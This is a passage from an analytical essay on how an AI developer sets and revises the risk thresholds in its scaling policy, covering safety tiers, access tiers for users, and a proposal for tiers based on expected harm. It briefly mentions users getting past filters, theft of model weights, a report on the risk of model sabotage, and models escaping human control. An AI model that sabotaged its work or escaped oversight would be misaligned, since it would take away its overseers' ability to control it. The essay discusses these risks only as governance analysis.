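Anthropic chose the higher tier, the more burdensome option, without proof that it had to. This is good evidence against the view that developers always label too low. Anthropic later described the burden on its operations as reasonable, though, so the decision is weaker evidence of what it would do if a threshold meant halting a profitable model. In the same month that it chose the higher tier, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, reasoning that dangerous users were more likely to get past the filters than to steal the model. But a single employee who stole a model and posted it online could give everyone an unfiltered copy, so the small number of potential thieves only partly justifies the change.

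The second decision concerned the threshold for AI research. On 10 November 2026 the company told investors in an amended prospectus that it now considered this threshold crossed. It based that judgement on its expectations for future models and its general pace of research, not on how current models had performed. The policy allows this, since it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the previous version of the prospectus had said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. A technical report dated one day earlier said that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner notes that the report and the amended prospectus can both be right, because the report is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the research is heading.

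A trigger based on expectation leaves time to build safeguards, whereas one that waits for proof may come too late. Outsiders can't easily check a forecast, though. Anthropic's motive for this admission is also hard to judge. A company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides a serious risk, which gives it a reason to be candid. But telling investors that its research is speeding up is also good advertising, so the admission may have been less against Anthropic's interests than it first appears.

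It is also unclear what the new label triggers. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model. On a literal reading, a statement about future models doesn't make any current model highly capable, so the company could be over the threshold without yet needing that review. The policy would be easier to follow if it listed separately what the company's label requires and what each model's label requires.

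### One model, two sets of safeguards

A developer can avoid some of these all-or-nothing decisions by assigning tiers to users. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for biology and computer security. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

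Like other checks on who the users are, this lets a developer keep a strict public filter without blocking approved laboratories. The developer can also withdraw one laboratory's approval without announcing anything about how dangerous the model is, which makes a mistake easier to correct.

But the developer now has to classify its customers. Anthropic described a plan for this in October 2024, under which staff would judge how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its work would be. Applicants have an incentive to describe their work favourably, so users can now game the categories instead of the developer. The developer also earns money from the customers it approves. Random checks of what approved organisations do with the model would help more than a longer application form.

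Access tiers also don't address some dangers. A thief who copied the underlying model could run it without Fable's filters, so security has to match the risk of the unfiltered version. The threshold for AI research mostly concerns the developer's internal use of the model, where neither public tier applies.

### Learning, or moving the line?

The kinder reading of the revisions is that Anthropic wrote its first thresholds before anyone knew what dangerous models would look like, and has corrected them as evidence came in. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. The personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that the policy always allowed for changes, including dropping key commitments if rivals made no similar ones, but acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the company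 was binding itself.

The other reading is that Anthropic moves a threshold when a model comes near it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the February rewrite abandoned many commitments, including a commitment not to proceed if that would be dangerous. The timing gives this reading some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold. The remaining threshold requires AI to replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or to double the pace of progress.

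The same episode also fits the first reading. The lower threshold required Anthropic to explain how it was limiting the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it thought the model was below that threshold. And regardless of who benefits, a threshold that nobody can measure is a good candidate for removal.

Counting how many changes went each way helps only a little. Of the six revisions, the March 2025 one mainly added thresholds, and the direction of the May 2026 one is unclear from its description. The other four made a threshold harder to cross or its consequences less binding. If good-faith revisions were equally likely to go either way, at least four out of five would loosen the rules about 19 percent of the time. Good-faith revisions might also lean that way if the first drafts were deliberately cautious.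 Twelve out of thirteen would be much harder to explain as good-faith revision.

A better record would show how the company's latest models measured up against the old definition when it adopted the new one. If none of them was near the old threshold, the revision had no practical effect at the time, and the company more likely made it because of something it had learned. If a model would have crossed the old threshold but falls short of the new one, the company should have to explain that case specifically. Anthropic's list of changes gives reasons and links to past versions, but it doesn't include these comparisons. Adding them would take little work, because the company has already tested the models.

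It would also help to know when staff first proposed each change and which test results they had seen by then. A proposal that predates the results can't be a reaction to them. The company could give these dates to an outside reviewer if publishing them would reveal too much. Anthropic already pays an outside reviewer to check, about once a year, whether it followed its own procedures, and that reviewer could compare the dates during the same check.

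### Tiers based on expected harm

In June 2025, after a meeting of experts at Oxford, Caputo and colleagues proposed basing tiers on how likely and how severe a harm is, instead of on what a model can do in a test. In their illustration, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. A developer could move a system to a lower tier by strengthening its safeguards. An existing model could also move to a higher tier without changing, if a skilled terrorist group emerged or someone found a new way past the filters.

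Developers would classify each system at set points:

- before the main training, from a forecast based on computing power, data and design
- at checkpoints during that training
- when it ends
- after the later training that shapes how the model behaves
- after release, if the model's abilities or the threats change substantially

Fixed decision points address the problem that kept the terrorism alert at yellow. When a decision is due on a set date, someone has to defend keeping the old label too, and a change looks more like routine than like an alarm or an all-clear. But a schedule can't make the decider honest. Caputo and colleagues expect competition to tempt companies to cut corners, especially with their strongest systems, and they want governments and the public to decide how much risk is acceptable.

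The larger difficulty is measuring the risk. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 percent yearly chance that a model will contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, but if the true chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, the expected harm could be from 10 to 1,000. If the boundary between tiers is 300 expected deaths a year, the best estimate puts the model in the lower tier, but it could belong in the higher one.

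Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers for such cases, with wider buffers in higher tiers and where measurement is poorer. To cover a tenfold error, the developer in the example would have to treat anything above 30 expected deaths as if it were above 300, which would move the model up a tier. The buffer protects the public from optimistic guesses and gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests. If research narrowed the possible error to a factor of two, the buffered boundary would rise to 150, and the model could move back down.

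If the margin of error stays wide, though, nearly every advanced model will end up in the top tier, and the label will be as uninformative as a permanent yellow was. The proposal therefore suits some dangers better than others. People in computer security have long measured attacks, and small incidents will probably come before large ones, so developers can check their estimates against events. No such record exists for models that escape human control, so Caputo and colleagues would use scenarios and, where those fail, capability tests, which are roughly what developers started with.
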